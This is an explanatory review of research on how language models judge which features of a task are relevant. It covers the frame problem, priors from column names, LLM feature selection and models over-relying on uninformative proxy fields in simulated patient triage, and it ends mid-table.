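# How language models decide which features of a task are relevant, and where that judgment fails

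## What it means for a feature to be relevant to a task

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text that continues or answers it. Almost every task it is given contains more information than the answer needs, so the model has to determine, in effect, which parts of the input are relevant. For example, a word problem might say that a village hall has 40 chairs and its committee buys 15 more at 20 euros each. If the question is how many chairs the hall has now, the answer is 55, and the price is irrelevant. If the question about the same facts is how much the purchase cost, the answer is 300 euros, and the price is relevant but the original 40 chairs are not.

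The problem itself determines which features bear on the answer, and here we can work them out by arithmetic. To find out whether a model uses the price, we can change it from 20 to 30 and see whether the model's answer changes. What the model says it uses is more output text, which may not match what it does use. A model could write that the price is irrelevant and still answer 75, or list all three numbers as important and answer 55. It is easy to measure one of these three things and draw a conclusion about another.

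### Defining relevance

In machine learning, a feature is any property of a task's input that could help produce an answer, such as a number, a sentence, a field in a record or the position of an option in a list. For a task with a determined answer, a feature is relevant if changing it, with everything else kept the same, can change the correct answer. For example, if the task is to find the largest of 3, 8 and 40, the 3 is relevant because changing it to 50 changes the answer, even though changing it to 4 does not. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) discusses a logical definition for true-or-false features, under which a feature is relevant if it appears in every formula that expresses the rule. The two definitions agree when all combinations of values can occur, because a formula can then omit any feature that never changes the answer. People can still disagree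 about particular cases, and researchers dispute whether some of the "irrelevant" clauses in mathematics tests really are irrelevant.

Many tasks involve predicting an outcome rather than finding a determined answer. In these tasks, a feature is relevant if it adds information about the outcome given the other features. If Y is the outcome, X is the feature and S is all the other features, then X is relevant if P(Y | X, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some values that actually occur. The definition includes the other features because a feature may be informative only in combination with them. For example, suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four settings are equally common. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the probability that the lamp is lit at one half, but knowing both positions determines whether it is lit. Testing each switch separately would therefore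 make both seem irrelevant.

The probabilities used to define relevance have to describe the cases a predictor will meet, not just those already collected. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives the example of a program that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine every diagnosis in a set of medical records. The program picks the patient's social security number, which uniquely identifies each patient in the records but doesn't help diagnose a new one.

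Suppose a school records study time in both hours (H) and minutes (M), and someone wants to predict exam marks. Once M is known, H adds nothing: P(mark | H, M) = P(mark | M). The same is true of M once H is known. Neither column is relevant by the definition above, yet deleting both would remove study time from the data. John and colleagues found this problem in an artificial example where one feature is always the negation of another. Either can be removed, they write, "but we must have one of them". They therefore distinguish two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information given all the others, and weakly relevant if it does not but adds information given some smaller set of them. Hours and minutes are both weakly relevant, provided study time predicts marks, and a workable notion of relevance has to include both degrees.

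Because the two columns are duplicates, a fair test also has to change the hours and minutes together. Changing only the hours makes the record contradict itself, and a model that ignores the hours makes no mistake if it reads the minutes.

An extra feature, even an irrelevant one, would never hurt a predictor that knew the true probabilities, since the predictor could ignore it. Kohavi and John make this point and then show that practical programs fall far short of this ideal. They tested C4.5, a widely used program of the time that builds decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions about the features. On a problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features, C4.5 misclassified 24.3% of cases, but with only the three relevant features it misclassified 11.1%.

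Informative features can also reduce accuracy. John and colleagues built a problem in which four features determine the answer, a fifth is random, and a sixth matches the answer 75% of the time. The sixth is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the thing of interest but is not that thing, and decision-tree programs put it at the top of the tree. When a search procedure removed features that hurt accuracy, the error of one such program, C4.5, fell from 18.8% to zero. So if an extra sentence in a prompt makes a model's answer worse without changing the question, the fault lies with the model.

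### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

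Suppose the chair problem has only two possible answer tokens, "55" with a logit of 5 and "75" with a logit of 3. The probability of 55 is then about 0.88. If the mention of a price raises the logit of 75 to 4, the probability of 55 drops to about 0.73, but 55 is still the most likely answer. An irrelevant feature can therefore change a model's probabilities without changing its top answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. Much of this revision happens through attention heads. At each position, a head scores the tokens up to that point, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the weights as reflecting contextual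 relevance, which is fair if "relevance" means usefulness for the predictions that training rewarded. No step in the calculation checks whether a token bears on the correct answer. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a distractor (material in the prompt that does not bear on the correct answer but may change the model's answer) always gets some weight, though it may be negligible.

The scoring rules come from training, which adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and each adjustment makes the actual next token a little more probable. Instruction tuning continues this process on examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, people or automatic checks reward them, and training makes the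 better-rewarded kinds of response more likely. A reward for a correct answer doesn't show which features led to that answer. This matters for goal misgeneralization, in which a model trained on a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal.

A model can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. If the solutions to three example problems leave out the price, the model may be more likely to leave it out when solving a fourth.

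### Reliance and salience

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. The philosopher Dennett (1984) used much the same test on people in *Cognitive Wheels*. He judged whether someone making a midnight snack was acting intelligently by considering what that person would have done on learning that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive.

Salience is how strongly a feature draws a model's processing, whether or not the feature is relevant. A standard grammar test helps separate salience from relevance. Researchers give a model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The correct verb is "are". The singular noun "cabinet" may well be salient because it is right next to the verb, but it has no bearing on the verb's number. From a large body of such tests, Millière and Buckner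 conclude that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure, including links between distant words. A model may therefore process "cabinet" heavily and still get the verb right.

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as singular or plural from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Millière and Buckner point to an experiment that tested this dependence: erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations directly impaired its choice of verb.

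### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers were asking how a system can know what it may ignore long before there were language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted programs to reason in formal logic, ran into what they called the frame problem. A program that knows that painting a box changes its colour cannot conclude that the box stays where it was unless someone writes that down too. With M actions and N properties, someone must write nearly M × N statements about what does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* describes this narrow version as more or less solved, but philosophers had by then taken up a wider one. Dennett describes a robot that must rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to label implications as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing the thousands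 it may ignore when the bomb goes off. Jerry Fodor held that no boundary drawn in advance will work, because anything could turn out to be relevant. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not help either, because that depends on the task. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and reach the shelf, which matters if it is cleaning.

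People who write recipes, proofs and repair manuals mention much of what matters and leave out most of what doesn't. A program that learns to predict their text picks up expectations about both, so nobody has to write the rules of relevance by hand. Researchers such as Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank had earlier tried to give programs similar expectations by supplying stock scenarios that specified what to attend to. Dennett thought these programs did fairly well when the world matched their stereotypes but typically could not recover gracefully when it didn't. Pretraining provides vastly more stereotypes and a far more flexible way of combining them.

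His worry still applies in a different form, because pretraining rewards predicting text. If most school problems use every number they state, then a stated price is decent evidence that the worked solution will contain it. The price is therefore relevant to predicting what a textbook would print next, even though it is irrelevant to the number of chairs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue more generally that a productive way to understand these models is to analyse the goal they were trained to achieve. Using this approach, they found surprising weaknesses in the models of the time, on tasks as simple as counting words or reversing a list. An inherited judgment is an expectation about what matters that comes from training rather than from the evidence in the task at hand. It may be an excellent guide, but training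 on text does not guarantee that it fits the task.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that only a living thing with its own goals has to work out what is relevant in an open-ended world. An algorithm, they say, never faces that question because it stays in a small world whose rules fix its problems beforehand, "explicitly or implicitly". Whether this holds for a language model depends heavily on what "implicitly" covers, since the model's rules come from trillions of words about the open-ended world. Even if the paper is right about organisms, the treasurer has supplied a goal, and a model that answers 75 has misjudged the price by the treasurer's standard.

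*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 models on the wider frame problem with a written prompt. The prompt listed ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building close to collapse. The models had to identify which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route after a path closed. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, and several of the smallest models scored close to zero. This is weak evidence because a single model, ChatGPT-4o, graded all the answers, and the scores measure which facts the answers identify as relevant, which may differ from the facts the models use. The prompt also supplies the ten candidates, whereas much of the frame problem is about where such a list would come from.

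### Three kinds of failure

A model can use an irrelevant feature, as when it adds the price to the number of chairs and answers 75. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o. When asked "what is the bird's nest?" with a lowercase "w", the model described the stadium in Beijing, but with a capital "W", it described the nest that birds build. The paper shows only one answer to each version, though, and models usually choose their words partly at random, so the difference could be due to chance.

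A model can also neglect something relevant. If the committee sends five of the new chairs back, the answer is 50, and a model that still writes 55 has missed a relevant sentence. Ignoring whatever looks out of place is a crude way to handle distractors, and it would make this failure more common, because relevant details such as the poisoned turkey can look out of place too.

A model can also use a relevant feature but give it the wrong weight. This can happen with the doubled study-time column if the model uses Naive Bayes, a simple prediction method that treats every feature as separate evidence. Suppose passing and failing start out equally likely, and a certain study time is three times as common among students who pass. The correct probability of a pass for a student with that study time is 0.75. When the same time appears in two columns, Naive Bayes applies the factor of three twice,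 which gives odds of nine to one, or a probability of 0.9. Kohavi and John observe that this method holds up well when irrelevant features are added but may degrade quickly when correlated features are added, even relevant ones, so a method that resists distractors may still weight relevant features badly.

Wrong weights are also harder to catch. The model has made an error if its count of chairs changes when the price changes, or if it doesn't change when the number of returned chairs does. A prediction from study time should change when study time does, so checking it requires knowing by how much. Counting correct answers may not reveal the problem either, since 0.75 and 0.9 both predict a pass.

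## What models already believe about which features matter

A model's prior about relevance is what it expects to matter before it sees the evidence in the prompt. This prior is hard to observe when the examples make the rule clear, because a model that learned the rule from them and a model that expected it all along give the same answers. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, therefore used ambiguous examples. In one task, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. They then asked the model to label a positive restaurant review. The examples support both answers equally, so the choice has to come from the model.

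Si and colleagues tested which of two features a model follows when the labels in its prompt fit both. They used two models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: davinci, which had only been through pretraining, and text-davinci-002, which had also had instruction tuning. Each prompt held 16 examples, and the test used 1,200 texts on which the two features disagreed. The score is the share of answers that match each feature, so 50% means no preference. When the label could stand for the sentiment or the final punctuation mark, davinci followed the sentiment 98.3% of the time and text-davinci-002 99.1%. When it could stand for the sentiment or the subject of the text, they followed the sentiment 56.1% and 92.4% of the time. A preference for simple rules wouldn't explain the punctuation result, since an exclamation mark is easier to check than a sentiment. Sun and Saparov (*Do Language Models Follow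 Occam's Razor?*, 2025) found that newer models also often give explanations that fit the observations but aren't the simplest.

Another task paired two sentences, and the label could mark either whether the first implied the second or which genre they came from. Here davinci followed the genre 88.5% of the time, while text-davinci-002 followed the implication 65.9% of the time. Instruction tuning may have changed which feature the model treats as relevant, but davinci may also have been bad at judging implication. Even when half of the examples clearly favoured implication over genre, it followed implication only 53.4% of the time. If a model can barely compute one feature, it will follow another that it computes easily, whichever it would otherwise favour.

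Si and colleagues also tried to override the preferences. When they changed half of the examples to favour subject over sentiment, text-davinci-002 went from following the subject 7.6% of the time to 99.3%. The same change in favour of punctuation raised how often it followed punctuation from 0.9% to only 2.0%, and even an explicit instruction to go by the final punctuation mark raised this to only about 15%. These models date from 2020 and 2022, and current ones follow instructions far better, but it is still interesting that the same amount of evidence overturned one judgment and barely changed another.

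### How a prior combines with evidence

Probability theory has a rule for how far evidence should move a judgment. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of example 1 × likelihood ratio of example 2 × ...

An example's likelihood ratio is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis.

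Suppose a model has to predict the price of sending a parcel, which depends on either weight or distance. Before it sees any prices, it gives weight odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. Each example it then sees is twice as probable if distance sets the price, so each one halves the odds on weight, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and finally 0.5625. After three examples, weight is still slightly ahead, with a probability of 0.53. The fourth lowers that to 0.36, so the model now favours distance. A model that started with even odds would have favoured distance after the first example.

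The model's top answer would therefore stay the same for three examples and then change suddenly. The rule also holds only if each example adds new evidence, so four copies of the same parcel should count once, just as study time given in both hours and minutes should count once.

The ambiguous reviews had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the answers to them showed the prior odds. The failure with punctuation is harder to interpret, because either the model started with very high prior odds against punctuation or it barely detected that punctuation matched the labels. In the second case, each example's likelihood ratio would be close to 1 for that model. An experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately to tell these explanations apart.

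### What column names are worth

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the prior by giving or withholding a table's column names. They collected 20 tables of real measurements from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and dental anatomy. Each prompt contained some complete rows and one row whose missing target value the model had to predict. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

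The main measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always gives the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

Given feature names but no example rows, the models had a median R² of −0.335, which is worse than guessing the average. With five example rows, the median was 0.346 with names and almost exactly zero without them. Names raised the score in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Three strong conventional methods, which learn from the numbers alone, had a median of −0.081 on the same five rows. With 100 rows, the conventional methods reached 0.846, close to the models' 0.865, and names added only 0.04. Bayesian updating predicts this smaller benefit, since a prior counts for less as evidence accumulates.

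A name can help in several ways. It can show that a column matters, in which direction it pushes the target, and what size of number to expect. Ma and colleagues separated some of these by spoiling the names in different ways, always with five example rows:

| Names in the prompt | Change in median R² compared with no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, but values rescaled | +0.234 |
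| Names shuffled among the columns | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

The rescaling multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor between 5 and about 32. That made the numbers implausible for their names but left each name on the right column. The models kept about two thirds of the benefit, so most of it didn't depend on knowing typical sizes. Shuffling the names removed nearly all of the benefit, even though they still belonged to the right subject. The small gain that remained may not come from the shuffled names, because the target kept its correct name, which alone was worth 0.063.

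The models used the names without being told to, and adding an instruction to treat the names as informative raised the median R² by only 0.014. Memory of the datasets is unlikely to be the main explanation. Six of the 20 tables came out after the models' training data ended, and with five rows the language models had a smaller percentage error than the conventional methods on all 20. Three of those six are weaker tests, because they hold June 2026 records from bike and bus services that have published similar data for years.

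In a separate run, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Ma and colleagues removed every word that appeared in the prompt and counted the remaining terms typical of each field. As the prompts went from no names to all names, the count per reasoning trace rose from 1.0 to 13.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.6 to 17.2 for Qwen3.5-397B. On the structural engineering tables, stiffness and failure came up in the traces. So names call up knowledge from training. But writing out the reasoning didn't make predictions more accurate overall, and the main results come from models that answered directly, so the traces may not describe how the models made those predictions.

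### Names against numbers

In a real table, the column names and the numbers describe the same relation, so a model could make an accurate prediction from either. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which only the names could indicate which of two possible relations applied.

One task was to predict how far a beam bends under a load. The deflection is C / (width × depth³), where C is a constant, so depth matters much more than width. In every example row the width and depth were equal, so swapping the two column names would have fitted the examples just as well. The row to predict had unequal values, so its answer depended on which column was named width and which depth. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep.

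To score a model, the researchers asked for predictions on both versions of such a pair and compared the ratio of the predictions with the ratio from the formula, taking logarithms of both:

relation score = log(predicted ratio) / log(ratio from the formula)

A model scores +1 if it predicts that the first beam bends a quarter as much as the second, and 0 if it predicts the same deflection for both. It scores −1 if it predicts that the first beam bends four times as much, because it has swapped the roles of width and depth. Width and depth are both relevant here, so the score measures how a model weights them.

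The median score was positive for all 25 formulas with the correct names, and negative for all 25 when the researchers swapped the names without changing any numbers. When neutral descriptions replaced the names, the median was between 0.00 and 0.02 for every formula. The researchers also reversed the column order in half the cases, so a preference for the first column would have cancelled out.

For 12 of the formulas, they then tested what happened when the names and numbers conflicted. They replaced up to all five example rows with rows that had unequal inputs and followed the swapped formula, as if someone had put the headings on the wrong columns. Without names, the median score fell from 0 with no contradicting rows to −0.858 with five. With names, it fell from 0.89 only to −0.24. Without names, about 2.4 contradicting rows would have produced that same score.

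Their measure of how strongly a model holds on to the names is the prior weight. If T is the relation score, the prior weight is

(T with names − T without names) / (1 − T without names).

This measure is 0 if the names make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples. With five contradicting rows, it is (−0.24 + 0.858) / (1 + 0.858), or about 0.33. Its average over one to five contradicting rows was 0.43.

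The prior weight varied widely between tasks. It was 0.17 for a formula that combines bending and twisting in a shaft, and 1.00 for the shear strength of soil, which is the soil's cohesion plus a fraction of the pressure on it. In the soil task, the median score stayed at +1.00 even when all five rows contradicted the names. Without names, the same rows took the score to −0.97, so they were clear enough.

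Whether that is a mistake depends on what the prediction is for. An engineer who wants to know the strength of a real soil would be right to trust the formula over the table. But the task was to predict another row of the same table, and for that, a pattern that holds in all five rows is a better guide than the headings.

### How well the updating rule fits

Ma and colleagues tested whether the shift from names to numbers follows the updating rule. They modelled an observer that considers only two hypotheses, the original formula and the swapped one. The observer's prior log odds in favour of the names are a, and each contradicting example subtracts b. After k such examples, the probability of the original formula is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − kb))), and the predicted relation score is twice this probability minus 1. Without names, a is zero. Their key assumption is that b is the same with and without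 names, so names change where the observer starts but not how much it learns from each example.

They fitted a and b to each model's behaviour on prompts with 20 example rows. The first two columns of figures in the table are medians across tasks from that fit. The prior weight comes from the prompts with five rows.

| Model | Prior probability of the relation the names imply | Factor by which each contradicting example multiplies the odds of the rival | Prior weight |
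|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 1.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.04 |

Claude Opus 4.5 starts at the same 9 to 1 odds as the parcel example, but each example shifts the odds by a factor of 1.35 rather than 2, so by the rule it would take eight examples to reverse its judgment. The three models with the strongest priors also learned the most from each example, so a strong prior doesn't mean that a model is insensitive to evidence in general.

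The observer's predictions were fairly good for four of the models. When the researchers fitted it only to prompts with up to five contradicting rows, its predictions for 8, 12, 16 and 20 rows correlated with the observed prior weights at between 0.870 and 0.997. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each rests on four points and the predicted and observed weights both mostly fall as rows are added. For single tasks, the typical error in the predicted relation score was between 0.26 and 0.58, on a scale from −1 to +1.

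DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception. Its correlation was −0.799, and it moved towards the contradicting rows much faster than the observer predicted. Names also changed how much it learned from each example, multiplying b by 2.2, which breaks the assumption that names affect only the starting point. Perhaps a model that knows what the columns are can make more sense of the numbers in them, but the experiment doesn't test this. A general test of fit didn't reject the observer for DeepSeek-V3.2 (P = 0.15), but a more specific test found a clear discrepancy. The general test therefore probably can't detect moderate departures from the rule, so the other four models' results on it are only mild support for the observer.

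Fitting the rule also doesn't mean using the evidence well. The contradicting rows came straight from a formula, and the two formulas gave answers at least 25% apart, so someone who knew that only those two were possible could have identified the right one from one such row. The models had to work out the possible formulas themselves, and they treated each row as weak evidence that favoured the rival formula by a factor of at most 1.58.

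A strong prior helps when the examples are ambiguous but hurts when they contradict it. With 20 ambiguous rows, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were off by 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 46%. Ma and colleagues point out that new scientific observations are often few and at odds with what people already believe, so a model with a strong prior may discount the most important ones. They suggest a model with a weaker prior may suit such work better.

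### Choosing features from their names

If names carry this much information, a model might be able to choose the relevant columns of a table without seeing any data. Statisticians call this task feature selection and usually do it by computing how each column relates to the target.

Early results were encouraging. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models the name of a feature and the outcome to predict, such as blood pressure and heart failure, and asked for an importance score between 0 and 1. They then trained an ordinary statistical predictor on the highest-scoring features and measured its accuracy on new cases. Across 14 small datasets, with 30% of the features kept, GPT-4's choices were competitive with those of the LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear formula to the training data while pushing the weights of less useful features to zero. GPT-4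 made its choices without access to that data. It also did well on datasets newer than its own training data, and on hospital records with about 3,000 features.

Jeong and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, because two datasets with identical column names can hold very different data. Smaller models were much less reliable. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for instance, did well on one of the newer datasets but performed close to chance on another.

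GPT-4 did about as well when it scored each feature separately as when it ranked them all together. But separate scores can't account for overlap between features. Study time in hours and study time in minutes would both score high, so picking only a few top features would waste a place on the duplicate.

Results two years later were less favourable. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) compared language models with four statistical selectors on six datasets. The language models saw the feature names and a summary of each column, such as its mean and range, but nothing about how the columns related to the target. The final predictor was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

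On the three datasets with a category to predict, the predictor's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The average score was 0.819 with the features Qwen2.5-7B selected, 0.878 with those the larger Llama-3.3-70B selected, and between 0.889 and 0.910 with the statistical selectors. On the three datasets with a number to predict, the mean R² was 0.571 with Qwen's selections and 0.682 with Llama's, which was better than two of the four statistical methods.

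Qwen kept only about 30% of the features, which might explain part of its disadvantage. To check this, Memar and colleagues limited the statistical methods to about a third of the features, fitted them only on training data, and compared them with a version of Qwen they had trained by reinforcement learning to select features. The statistical methods still did better on five of the six datasets.

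The two papers conflict less than it may seem. GPT-4 is far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters, and Jeong and colleagues had already found small models unreliable. Memar and colleagues' predictor also coped well with surplus features, averaging 0.909 and 0.701 without any selection, about as good as the best selection. Dropping columns therefore brought little benefit and some risk. Neither paper tests a leading model from 2026, and such a model may well choose better, but no model can learn from column names alone how the columns behave in a particular sample.

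To isolate the effect of names, Memar and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B choose the same number of features from a table with the original names, with anonymous labels, or with the names shuffled among the columns. On datasets where the target was a number, the original names gave an average R² 0.196 higher than anonymous labels and 0.161 higher than shuffled names. On the other datasets, the average differences were below 0.02. Each average covers three datasets, and most of the R² gain comes from one about Parkinson's disease, where R² rose from 0.296 to 0.712.

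Shuffling the names hurt performance most on a dataset of house prices, where R² fell from 0.886 to 0.542. Anonymous labels had lowered it by only 0.032 there, so misleading names were much worse than none. Qwen tended to pick the same names as before, even though they were now on different columns, and its two sets of choices had no actual column in common. It still followed the names when the column summaries in the prompt were correct.

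The researchers also hid the target's name in this test, so Qwen had to choose relevant features without knowing what they were supposed to predict. The test may therefore mostly measure which names sound informative in general. Column names often reveal the subject, though. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, adding the target's name to a prompt that already had the feature names raised the median R² by only 0.009.

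### Checking a model's judgment against data

LLM-Select chooses features directly from a model's scores. An earlier method does the same with the model's probabilities of answering yes or no when asked whether to use a feature. If the scores are wrong, nothing corrects them. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Statsformer, which uses data to set how much the scores count.

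In Statsformer, a language model scores every feature once. Statsformer then trains several conventional predictors, each at different levels of trust in those scores. The LASSO, for example, penalizes the use of each feature. Statsformer multiplies this penalty by roughly v^(−α), where v is the feature's score and α is the level of trust, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At α = 1, the penalty is multiplied by about 1.1 for a feature with a score of 0.9 and by 10 for a feature with a score of 0.1, so the predictor needs much stronger evidence to use the second feature. At α = 2, the factors are about 1.2 and 100. At α = 0, both are 1, so the scores have no effect.

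Statsformer next tests every version by dividing the rows into several groups, training on all but one, predicting the remaining group, and repeating this until it has a prediction for every row. It then looks for the weighted mixture of versions whose predictions have the smallest error. Versions that ignore the language model are always among the candidates, so bad scores should get little weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the result is very likely to be no worse than the best possible mixture plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows.

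The researchers tested Statsformer on eight datasets, mostly with scores from OpenAI's o3. The scores helped most on a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 features and only 189 cases, where they reduced the error rate by 25.9% compared with the same system without them. On most of the other datasets the reduction was below 5%, and on one it was zero. The researchers also inverted the scores, so that the features o3 had rated least relevant got the most support. Statsformer then did about as well as the version with no scores.

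Better scores might improve results much more. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with perfect knowledge of which features mattered. The gains were large when there were many more features than cases, but close to zero with 500 cases and 30 features, because the data already contained most of the information the scores could add.

The check is least reliable when the table has few rows, which is also when the prior is most useful. The held-back data then give a noisy result, and the error term in the guarantee is at its largest. The held-back rows also come from the same table as the rest, so a proxy that predicts the target throughout that table, and that the language model rates highly, will pass the check even if it doesn't predict the target in data from anywhere else.

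## Reliance on features that carry no evidence

A hospital's software may put one patient ahead of another because of their addresses. If the air is dirtier in one neighbourhood, the address carries information about people's lungs, and a program that ignored it would make worse predictions. Using the address is a mistake if health is the same in both neighbourhoods. A test that changes only the address can show that it affects the order of the patients, but not which of these cases applies.

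Bias audits of language models often record only whether the answer changes when a group-linked field changes. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, also worked out how much the answer should have changed. A model relies on a field too much if it gives the field more weight than the evidence supports, and too little if it gives the field less.

### Simulated patients with known risks

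Wu and Xiao had four models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-max.

In the main version, each patient is a list of twelve numbers. Eight of them, with names such as "creatinine marker", always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, with names such as "inflammation composite". The simulation puts each patient in one of two groups, which stand in for something like race, and the proxies tend to be higher in one group. The prompt never mentions the groups. Because the simulation computes the risk, the researchers can set how much the proxies contribute to it, from nothing to about a third of its variance. The prompt includes eighty earlier patients with their risk scores, so a model can try to work out which numbers matter.

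To measure reliance, the researchers change the proxies of one patient in each pair, the target. They give the target the proxy values it would have in the group with higher values, and then the values it would have in the other group. The target's eight other numbers stay the same, and so does the other patient. The model gets each version twice, once with the target listed first and once with the target listed second. The proxy-specific effect, in percentage points, is

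100 × the average over all pairs of (p_high − p_low).

Here p_high is the share of the two orders in which the model picks the target when the target has the higher group's proxies, and p_low is the same share when the target has the lower group's proxies. If a model picks the target in both orders with the higher group's proxies but in only one order with the lower group's, that pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that always picks whoever comes first gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a fixed preference for one position doesn't count as reliance on the proxies.

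The researchers compare this effect with the effect under the true rule, which uses every field's real weight and always picks the patient with the higher risk. If the proxies have no weight, replacing them never changes that choice, so the effect is zero.

A model has only eighty noisy examples, though, and may not be able to recover the true rule from them. The researchers therefore also fitted a Bayesian linear regression to the same eighty patients. It assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the twelve numbers plus a constant and some noise, and its prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. With the study's settings, its best estimate is the set of weights that minimizes

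sum of squared errors + 0.25 × sum of squared weights.

This learner isn't told which fields are useless, so chance patterns in the examples could lead it to use a proxy. But with twelve fields and useless proxies, its average reliance on the proxies was zero, and it put only 2% of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Reliance that barely responds to evidence

All four models relied on the useless proxies. The table shows the proxy-specific effect, in percentage points, as the researchers gradually increased the proxies' contribution to risk.

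| | Proxies predict nothing | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 6.1 | 17.2 | 27.3 |
| Learner with the same examples | 0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25.3 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the learner's was 0, and 21 points when the learner's was 23. An audit that measured only the model would give much the same result both times, even though nearly all of the reliance was excessive in the first case and it was about right in the second. The stronger evidence in the second case raised the appropriate amount of reliance, but DeepSeek's stayed roughly constant.

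Wu and Xiao summarized the adjustment by fitting a straight line that predicts a model's reliance from the learner's. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the learner does, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust at all. The slope averaged 0.05 across Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen and two sets of field names, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers varied more from run to run, and its slope in two further runs was 0.28, still far below 1.

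Accuracy was a poor guide to whether Qwen had learned to use the proxies. It misranked 38% of the pairs when the proxies were useless and 23% when they were strong, but most of that improvement came from a change in the true ranking. When the researchers scored Qwen's original choices against the new ranking, those choices accounted for 12 of the 15 points.

The models also learned little about the real rule from the examples. When the proxies were useless, the models misranked between 30% and 38% of the pairs, while the learner misranked 2%. A program that treated every high number as a bad sign would behave in much the same way, relying on the proxies about equally however informative they were. In a smaller test where the prompt stated the weight of every field, Claude's errors fell almost to zero and its reliance on the proxies was exactly zero. Claude could ignore a useless field when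 it was given the rule, but it couldn't work out from the examples that the field was useless.

### Levels, codes and names

To test whether models treat a larger number as a sign of greater need, Wu and Xiao sorted each useless proxy's values into four equal-sized bins. They labeled the bins either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Each code always stood for the same bin, including in the eighty examples, so both sets of labels carried the same information.

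| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
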